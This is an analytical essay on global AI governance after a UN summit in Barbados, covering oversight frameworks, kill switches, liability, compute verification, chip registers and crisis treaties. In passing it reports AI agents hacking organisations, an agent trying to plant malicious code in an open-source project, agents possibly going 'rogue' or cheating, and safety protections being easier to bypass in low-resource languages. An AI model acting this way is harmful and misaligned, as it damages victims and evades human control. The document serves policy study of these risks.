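Mottley owes much of her standing abroad to the Bridgetown Initiative, which she launched in 2022. It asked the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and rich governments to lend far more, on easier terms, to countries exposed to climate disasters. Most of the large sums have not arrived, but a smaller proposal, to let countries postpone debt payments after a natural disaster, has had more success. Barbados put a clause allowing this into its new bonds when it restructured its debts in 2018 and 2019, as Grenada had done a few years earlier. In June 2023, at a finance summit that Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris with Mottley's support, the World Bank announced a similar pause for small states that borrow from it. Grenada used its own clause after Hurricane Beryl in 2024.

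Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg why Barbados was chosen as host, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He said that the countries most exposed to a global problem should help make decisions about it, whereas debates on AI safety tend to centre on the countries that build the most advanced systems. He also saw rising concern among governments. In September, 135 leaders mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches, up from about 50 a year earlier.

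António Guterres, whose term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December, said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit. The panel had published a brief on building AI capacity the day before.

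### Who took part, and what they left out

More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. The UN had expected about 150, in person and online. Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages, and the United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state. Three days before the summit, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that UN officials had also announced ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior diplomat from the United States and some Chinese experts. Neither a diplomat nor an expert can commit a government to much, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of any promise from the United States or China.

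The organisers kept military AI off the agenda. Guterres still repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons, shortly after governments had extended the Geneva talks on them only until 2028.

The hosts issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, like the co-chairs' summary in Geneva, commits only the people who issued it. The organisers had not planned a negotiated text here either. In the call, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the hosts ask governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Mottley said that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

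### The framework that Guterres proposed

Guterres wants governments to create a Multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He listed six elements, which allAfrica (2026) reproduces from the UN's own news service:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
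- support so that every country can put the rest into practice

His timetable is less clear than the headlines suggested. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him calling on states "to develop within the next year" a framework with independent and credible oversight. At the closing press conference he asked them only to "begin discussions". A government that holds one meeting on the subject by November 2027 will have met the second request but not the first.

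Gill says countries can use the proposal, which is neither a treaty nor regulation, to build their own safety institutions. He expects them to make different choices, but wants them to share a vocabulary, comparable tests and lessons from accidents. A ministry would start from an agreed account of the risks, decide which matter most locally, and take the recommended measures against those. It would then insure against any remaining risk or prepare to withstand it. The US standards agency, NIST, has offered companies a broadly similar voluntary framework since 2023. The main benefit for Barbados would be that a test result from Singapore or London meant the same thing in Bridgetown.

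A non-binding framework also has practical advantages. It needs no ratification, and a US administration that rejects global governance of AI may tolerate advice it can ignore.

It is less clear how the oversight would work. An overseer would depend on developers' goodwill unless it had a right of access to their models, and that right would make the framework the regulation that Gill says it is not. Guterres has not named a body for the task. Until somebody does, the framework covers setting standards and perhaps incident reporting, but not verification.

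Much of the content predates the summit. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from the New York University research centre CIC, suggested in January that July's Dialogue in Geneva should work towards a common testing framework for frontier models, with shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and basic transparency requirements. The co-chairs' summary from Geneva did not mention testing. In Barbados, Guterres added a deadline and a demand for independent oversight. He also asked for openness about near misses.

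Reports of near misses are worth asking for. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, largely without fear of punishment, so airlines learn from errors that hurt nobody. The AISI agent's failed attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project was a similar near miss, and any country whose software depends on volunteers has reason to want to know about it.

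### The hacked bank and the off switch

When asked, Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency. She said the switch had to be a condition of sale, so that the buyer is "capable of saying, that's it. No more."

The bank's case is harder to settle by contract, because the agent may belong to a company that nobody in Barbados has bought anything from. A Barbadian court might hear the bank's lawsuit, but the company probably has no assets on the island. The bank would then need an American court to enforce the judgment, and the company would argue that the Barbadian court had no authority over it. Before suing, the bank would have to find out who had broken in, and some victims of Anthropic's models had not noticed the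 intrusion. A right to compensation is therefore of little use to victims unless developers must also tell them about the intrusion.

If the government buys from the company responsible, the company could agree in the contract to accept the authority of Barbadian courts, to report within two days any break-in that affects the island, and to carry insurance for the damage.

Barbados would need a treaty to cover everyone else's agents, and space law offers a precedent. Under a 1972 convention that the United States and the Soviet Union both joined, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and received three million. Governments bring these claims against each other, so the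 people harmed do not have to sue a foreign space agency. A similar rule for AI agents would make the US government liable for damage done by American laboratories' agents, which the present administration is very unlikely to accept.

The government can easily provide a switch for software it uses itself, because it can stop sending requests to the model. This would disrupt any hospital or tax office that relied on the software, so a useful clause would also cover the return of data and a replacement system. The government could also order internet providers to block a laboratory's service, although this would miss products that reach the same model through another company's servers. Neither measure would stop an agent attacking the island from a data centre in Oregon, which only the developer or the data centre's operator could do.

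The seller can also shut off access. In June, a US government order cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models. A Barbadian contract cannot override a US export order, but it could at least guarantee a refund and time to retrieve data.

### Whether small buyers can get such terms

Barbados produces less than 0.01% of the world's economic output. The 15 members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) together produce about 0.1%, far too little for a joint ban to deter a careless developer.

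But a seller has reason to accept a contract clause as long as complying costs less than losing the sale, even if the clause doesn't outweigh everything a developer gains by skipping safety checks. Promising to report break-ins within two days costs little for a company that expects few of them, so a refusal suggests to the buyer that the company may expect more.

Small states have bought together before. Eastern Caribbean countries have pooled their medicine orders since 1986 and paid less as a result. The Pan American Health Organization's vaccine fund, which began buying in 1979, serves about 40 countries and territories and has long asked suppliers for the lowest price they offer anyone. That is a condition of sale, as Mottley's switch would be. However, the fund's members include countries far larger than Barbados, and many vaccines have several makers. Frontier AI has few suppliers,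 though cheaper or open models are good enough for much government work, so buyers have alternatives.

A development bank could be the quickest way to get AI safeguards into countries' software contracts. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an official of the Inter-American Development Bank said the bank had the money and the convening power to turn regional cooperation on AI into a shared agenda. The official was not talking about purchasing, but the bank sets purchasing rules for the projects it finances, and it lends to 26 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Barbados. If it put a reporting duty and a right to switch off the software into its standard software contract, each country could use the clause without negotiating it alone with OpenAI. The clause on natural disasters reached more countries in much the same way, after the World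 Bank took it up.

Contracts would still leave large gaps. A bank may buy fraud-detection software from a local firm without knowing whose model it uses, and people who use a free chatbot accept whatever terms the provider sets. Mottley herself said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

In his video message, Macron made the stronger proposal that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of market access. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the call. If the EU made market access conditional on those principles, the Barbadian bank would gain more than Barbados could win for it by negotiating alone. Macron cannot impose the condition himself, because the EU sets most of the rules on selling AI models in France.

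### Five hundred response teams and six

According to World Bank figures that Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. These teams trace intruders, warn other possible victims and help to restore systems. The World Bank counts about 25 low-income countries, so most of them have no team. The bank classes Barbados as high-income, so the low-income figure does not cover it, and neither figure measures how good the teams are. But a country without a team would gain little from a prompt warning, because nobody would be there to act on it.

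Guterres cited the month's wave of technology outages and cyberattacks as a sign of growing danger. The US government and the companies concerned said they had found no link between the outages and no sign that attackers were responsible, so the outages are weak evidence about AI. They are a better argument for having response teams, which a country needs whatever causes an outage.

Testing in local languages is another part of preparedness. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN panel found that people can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The panel recommends writing test questions with native speakers. Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, cites a case from the panel's July report in which machine translation into or from Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern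 Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models do far worse in many languages, "from African languages to Caribbean creoles", but that more than 1,000 of these languages already have the foundations to catch up.

In Barbados such a test could show whether a model that answers emergency calls understands Bajan, the island's creole, as well as standard English. As Bhatia and colleagues point out, many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of test questions. Such tests would mostly catch everyday failures rather than a model that escapes control. Gill defends this wider view of safety by arguing that risks arise wherever people use AI without safeguards. He is right, but at Delhi the same widening pushed frontier risk out of the declaration. The organisers in Barbados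 gave each subject its own roundtable.

### Three billion dollars and no donor

Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with first pledges of about $3 billion. He had already proposed it at the Delhi summit in February. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, the money would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. He said $3 billion was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue, which is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion. Nine months after the Delhi summit, the hosts' closing statement in Barbados named no donor.

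Divided among the roughly 130 members of the Group of 77, the $3 billion fund would give each about $23 million. That would buy little of the computing power that participants in Barbados hoped countries could share through regional pools of chips, but it would pay for a lot of testing. Employing five evaluators in each of 100 countries, at $100,000 per evaluator, would cost $50 million a year, under 2% of the fund. Guterres did not list testing among the fund's purposes in February, but in Barbados he presented the fund partly as a way to build the institutions that oversee AI, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*.

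How the fund spends its money will matter as well as how much it raises. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's plans for spreading AI rely on private investment and so deepen dependence on the large companies whose power the panel worries about. A fund that mostly bought chips and cloud services would be open to the same criticism, but spending on salaries for local testers or on data in local languages would not. The panel considers such data the most reusable investment and the most neglected, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

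### What to look for by November 2027

The summit brought countries that buy frontier AI into a debate that the makers and their governments had dominated, but it did not change any developer's obligations. Mottley's two demands are easier to remember than anything in the framework. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, and most of those are likely to be buyers too.

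Governments could advance the framework at the second UN Dialogue in May 2027, the Swiss summit in June or the G20 summit in Manchester in December, which falls just after Guterres's one-year deadline. Even a voluntary text would be real progress if it named an overseer and specified what the overseer may see, but another statement of principles would not. A new Secretary-General with other priorities could also quietly let the idea lapse.

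A first large pledge to the fund would show that it has support beyond Guterres. Barbados would gain less from its share of the money than from a developer's promise to warn any affected country of a break-in within days, including countries that have signed none of the autumn's declarations. Mottley can also test her own idea without waiting for these meetings. Her government could write the reporting duty and the off switch into its next contract for an AI system and publish the terms, so that other small buyers would know whether a supplier had accepted them.

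## Plans for a coalition that does not wait for Washington and Beijing

Researchers and politicians have proposed four plans that a group of countries could begin before the United States and China agree to anything: an inspection agency, a common condition for selling AI models in their markets, pressure through the supply of chips, and a frontier model of their own.

### What an inspection agency would check

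Støre's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI suggested a similar body to vet safety standards and track the use of computing power. António Guterres liked the idea but said "only member states can create it", according to TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues that the UN should have staff inside AI laboratories, as the IAEA has in nuclear plants. British and American institutes already test models before release, and Accascina asks why the other 191 countries should go without that assurance.

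*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must establish that the training runs and models a developer declares are what it claims, and that nobody is using large amounts of computing power without declaring it.

The developer would deposit cryptographic fingerprints of its code, its data and the state of the model at regular intervals so that inspectors could check the training run. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun them on computers both sides trust and compare the results. If the developer has falsified 5% of the intervals, the chance that sixty random checks miss every false one is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Inspectors would also compare the total computation declared with the amount the chips could have done, judging by their electricity use. Baker and colleagues list six methods that could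 support each other.

| Method | What it provides | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a log of its own work | Some versions are common, but not yet safe against a determined owner |
| Network taps | A device vetted by both sides records traffic between chips | Needs research and new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of the total work done | Needs research |
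| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Ready |
| National intelligence | Evidence of concealment | In use, but hard for others to check |

The engineering needed to verify limits on frontier AI development is still immature, although Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that governments can constrain development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, so they would not be common before the early 2030s. A recorder at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world,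 proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is still a schematic design.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that giving people physical access to a data centre can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Ansari adds that equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. The IAEA already uses seals that show when someone has opened a container, though they do not prevent it.

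### Data centres that nobody declares

Undeclared sites are harder to monitor than declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably spot the large cooling plant of a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site a tenth of that size has the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one a hundredth of the size fits in a shipping container. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

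An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a month and California's threshold of 10^26 in nine and a half months. A patient developer could therefore train a model above either threshold at a site near the limit of what satellites can find. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s, and satellites could not find the smallest of these. An agency enforcing such a low limit would depend on tracking chips from the factory and on whistleblowers.

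### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA's inspectors look for a physical material, and they treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. That amount does not fall as physics advances, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year. A developer can also copy a finished model onto a few hard drives, and closing the data centre then achieves little.

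The two regimes also differ in whom they need to inspect. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency on those terms would fully inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya, but would see only what the United States and China chose to show it. This difference is the main reason to doubt that the nuclear model would work for frontier developers, and Accascina does not address it when arguing for a presence inside the laboratories.

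Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that safety institutes begin with joint evaluations, then agree safeguards and later try out inspections. As an incentive to join, only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. This incentive would influence the United Arab Emirates much more than the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Importers would also object if the scheme let a foreign government switch off their hardware. Ansari notes that the IAEA has no power to shut down a reactor remotely.

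A coalition could still begin with its own data centres. Several of the countries behind the September call host large ones or are building them, partly for American companies. Baker and colleagues want pilot projects and teams that try to cheat the equipment, and a small state could host both. Small states also have relevant experience. Austria has hosted the IAEA since 1957, and in 1972 Finland became the first country to bring a full safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force. A pilot in Finland would show whether the taps and meters work before anybody asks the United States to accept them, though it would not reveal what OpenAI is training in Texas.

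### The price of leaving twenty markets

A coalition could set conditions for selling AI to its own people, rather than inspect developers abroad. It might require outside tests before release and a report within two days of any escape. Franklin (2026) favours mandatory rules of this kind for every laboratory that operates in a middle power's territory, whatever the United States and China decide.

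Suppose a developer has yearly sales of $50 billion, spread across countries in proportion to their output. On IMF estimates for 2025, when the world produced about $117 trillion, it would put these sums at risk by refusing the condition:

| Countries that set the condition | Share of world output | Sales at stake per year |
|---|---|---|
| The ten small states that first signed the September call | 2.4% | $1.2 billion |
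| All twenty first signatories | 15% | $7.7 billion |
| The whole EU and the twelve signatories outside it | 25% | $12.5 billion |
| The same with Britain and Japan | 32% | $16 billion |

Testing would cost a developer far less than delay. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. A developer that funded an institute of that size alone would spend less than $70 million a year, little more than 0.1% of its sales. If its sales double every year and the tests set its whole business back by a month, it loses 5.6% of a year's sales, or $2.8 billion. On these figures, the ten small states could persuade the developer to pay for tests but not to wait a month, while the twenty signatories could persuade it to do both.

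The true loss could be smaller. American developers probably sell more at home than an even spread implies, and a developer short of computing power could use the capacity freed in Germany or Canada to serve other customers. The value of being first matters more. In the two-developer race described earlier, careless work brought such a large advantage that exclusion worked only if it covered 58% of sales. A company that expects a month's lead to decide who automates AI research first will not give up that lead to keep 15% or even 32% of its sales.

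Some industry leaders have accepted a delay of about this length in principle. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body, funded by the laboratories, that would examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The review would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition for entering the US market. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day or so, and that Hassabis had not explained how the body would get Chinese developers to take part. If the body is created, other countries could accept its results on condition that their own testers see the evidence. Meeting a second market's entry requirement would then add little burden for developers.

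A ban also hurts the country that imposes it. European governments spent much of 2026 asking for access to Mythos, so a developer might reasonably doubt that they would ban Mythos's successor. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that few countries outside Europe have followed the EU's lead on AI, and that many that might have done so have preferred light rules or deals with one of the two powers. The United States could also retaliate with tariffs. Latvia could not withstand those alone, so the members would have to agree in advance to respond together.

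Small states contribute little to the totals in the table, but they can make compliance easier for developers. If every member accepted tests run by Singapore's institute, a developer would go through one procedure instead of twenty. Estonia or Ireland could argue for the same text inside the EU, where they have votes. Norway and Iceland already apply most of the EU's market rules through the European Economic Area.

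### The Dutch machine and the American part

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment for them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the fast memory that goes with them. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each good on the nuclear export-control list.

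In theory, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan could slow the growth of computing power worldwide. If ASML stopped delivering machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they already have, so the effect would take a year or more to show. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts would work faster.

American law limits this power. The United States claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted less advanced equipment as well, both times after American pressure. The Dutch have never used this power against American interests. Doing so would put them at odds with the country that guarantees their defence. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would face the same problem.

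The Netherlands has also faced retaliation. In the autumn of 2025 it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months. The Netherlands has since joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, as has Norway, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. A member that cut off American chip supplies would be unlikely to benefit from it.

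A cut-off would also give both great powers a reason to build their own machines. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up the growth of the rival's own industry, and warns that China's investment may end the present concentration anyway. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that the number of years middle powers have left to act is in the low single digits, according to the podcast High Variance.

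Supplier countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could more easily ask for information than withhold machines. They could support a register that tracks every advanced chip from the factory to its data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to check such a register remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the trip there and back takes no more than ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The method can detect a violation without access to what the chip is computing, but it cannot stop one.

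The United States might welcome this part of the plan because it wants to catch chips smuggled to China. The method works best with many timing servers, and small states could host them. Much of the chip trade passes through Singapore, which could check shipments against the register. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. An inspection agency would need a register, though the register itself would not slow any developer down.

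### A frontier model of their own

The most expensive plan is for the coalition to build the frontier AI it now buys. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, argues that training suits joint funding because it is a large one-time cost, like writing a book, while running the model is like printing copies. Partners could train a model together, and each could then run it at home under its own law.

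The essay counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the coalition's strength because it includes people who moved to California years ago. The coalition is clearly behind in computing power, since Europe has only about 5% of the world's total. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they would have about 2.5% as many chips as the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted, and many users would have to share them.

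Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies, according to Reed, who interviewed him. That is $125 billion a year, or about 0.7% of the combined output of the first 20 signatories. If they split the cost in proportion to output, Norway would pay around $3.6 billion a year and Estonia $0.3 billion. The annual total is about a quarter of the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026, according to industry estimates cited by Wilkinson and colleagues.

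Shared projects have a mixed record. CERN made Europe a leader in particle physics, and Airbus overtook Boeing, though Airbus needed more than thirty years to do it. The partners in the ITER fusion reactor signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research operations to begin in 2034. A frontier model ten years late would be useless. The OECD essay recommends a few main sites and quick decisions, but both are hard to achieve if every member must get a fair share of the contracts.

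Small states can offer energy and sites for data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about 6% of what Norway generates and over 40% of what Iceland generates. Commitments so far are modest. In March 2026 Norway and Canada agreed to explore "collaboration in frontier models that establish safety and responsibility as a foundational design principle", according to the Norwegian government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026), but the statement includes no budget for a joint model.

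The obvious safety objection is that the project adds another competitor. American and Chinese developers would have one more rival to worry about, and the partners would face the same temptation to cut corners once they had spent $500 billion. Belfield's version answers this objection better because the United States would lead it and existing projects would gradually merge into it, reducing the number of competitors, which a project without the United States could not do.

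Supporters can reply that a public developer answers to voters who would suffer from an accident, and that it could aim to stay some months behind the frontier. A good second-rank model would still protect hospitals and ministries if the United States cut off access again, as it did in June. It would also make the market-access condition more credible, because governments could refuse a dangerous model and still have one to use. For these purposes the partners need a dependable model more than the best one, and a dependable model would cost much less than $500 billion. But the partners would lose the advantage Norway and Finland had in September, when neither had a developer of its own to promote.

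Spending part of the money on safety research would be cheaper. *Middle powers in AI governance* describes current funding for this research as negligible and says middle powers could make a large difference there. A laboratory in Tallinn, for example, can work on detecting deceptive models without first training one of the largest models itself.

### Leicht's case against the whole approach

Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) that safety advocates should stop asking middle powers to build global governance and instead help them pursue their own interests. According to Schwab and colleagues, he gives three reasons. The first is that no international text can bind a US government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. The second is that rules with effects abroad used to succeed partly because few politicians paid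 attention to them, but AI rules no longer go unnoticed. The third is that countries without a frontier developer suffer the disruption while getting few of the gains. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that by default most countries "capture all the risk" from frontier models. He concludes that middle powers should concentrate on how people and companies use AI inside their borders.

Much of this is hard to dispute, since none of the four plans forces the United States to do anything, and the coalition's members want access to American models at least as much as they want limits on them. Leicht's advice also suits small states. Barbados needs no one's permission to require backup systems in its hospitals, and those systems would help whether a model escaped or its supplier withdrew it.

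But better preparation at home does not make a dangerous model less likely. Schwab and colleagues accept that individual middle powers cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but argue that these countries can build the practical machinery around such treaties and close gaps in their own laws without waiting for a worldwide agreement. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied already have provisions in at least three of four areas, including evaluation and incident reporting, and parliaments could make more of these provisions binding without a summit.

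Public attention may also have the opposite effect from the one Leicht expects. The AI Act became harder to enforce when American politicians noticed it, but the July break-ins also made it politically riskier for a European government to do nothing. Franklin thinks the quarrel between the United States and its allies could also help, because China may listen more readily to European governments that no longer seem to speak for Washington. If China accepted some basic safeguards, Americans who want the same could argue that caution need not mean falling behind. Franklin admits that this relies on a good deal of hope, and China has since signed nothing that commits its developers to outside tests.

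### Writing the treaty before the accident

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that binding coordination on many aspects of AI is "close to impossible" at present and may become feasible only after a crisis. They recommend preparing now, because governments in an emergency use the plans and institutions they already have.

The paper compares three earlier crises. The 2008 financial collapse hurt all the major economies at once, regulators understood it fairly well, and governments had existing institutions to strengthen. The results included the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. After the WannaCry cyberattack in 2017, technical experts who already trusted each other shared information quickly. COVID-19 was a greater disaster than either, yet it left few lasting institutions, because governments quarrelled over its origin and the World Health Organization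 could not enforce anything.

They conclude that a crisis leads to lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all major powers, people trust the experts and some means of coordination already exists. July's break-ins met few of these conditions. People disagreed about whether the agents had gone "rogue" or merely cheated, and the known victims were a handful of organisations. Declarations followed, but no treaty, which largely fits their argument. The EU's formal questions and the promised channel between the United States and China show that a smaller shock can still prompt some action.

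The Chernobyl accident, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention only briefly, is the most useful precedent. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. By 26 September governments had finished a convention that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They could work so fast because the IAEA had published guidelines on the same subject the year before.

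A small state could draft the equivalent for AI now. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest fixing the scope and main duties in advance, leaving separate parts for governments to adapt to the event, and relying on existing bodies for enforcement. A first text might require notice within two days when a model escapes, a contact point staffed day and night, and help for any country that asks. Austria drafted the landmine treaty and Costa Rica helped negotiate the UN's resolution on AI, so both have the experience. Switzerland could put the draft on the agenda of its summit in June 2027, and Estonia could rehearse it with the companies.

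Wilkinson and colleagues also want safety institutes to have legal authority in an emergency, with triggers agreed beforehand, and they want developers to have tested ways of shutting a model down. Britain and the EU would have to provide most of this. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to failures caused by AI without a new treaty.

The weakness of this plan is that the first real crisis might be the catastrophe the rules were meant to prevent. Fear can also produce bad rules, and a draft from Vienna or San José might not fit the accident that happens. These are reasons to pursue the other plans as well, but a draft is still worth having because it takes little more than a few diplomats' time. A text limited to warning and assistance would also be easier for the great powers to accept than one that restrained their developers. The United States and the Soviet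 Union both signed the 1986 convention on the day it opened for signature.
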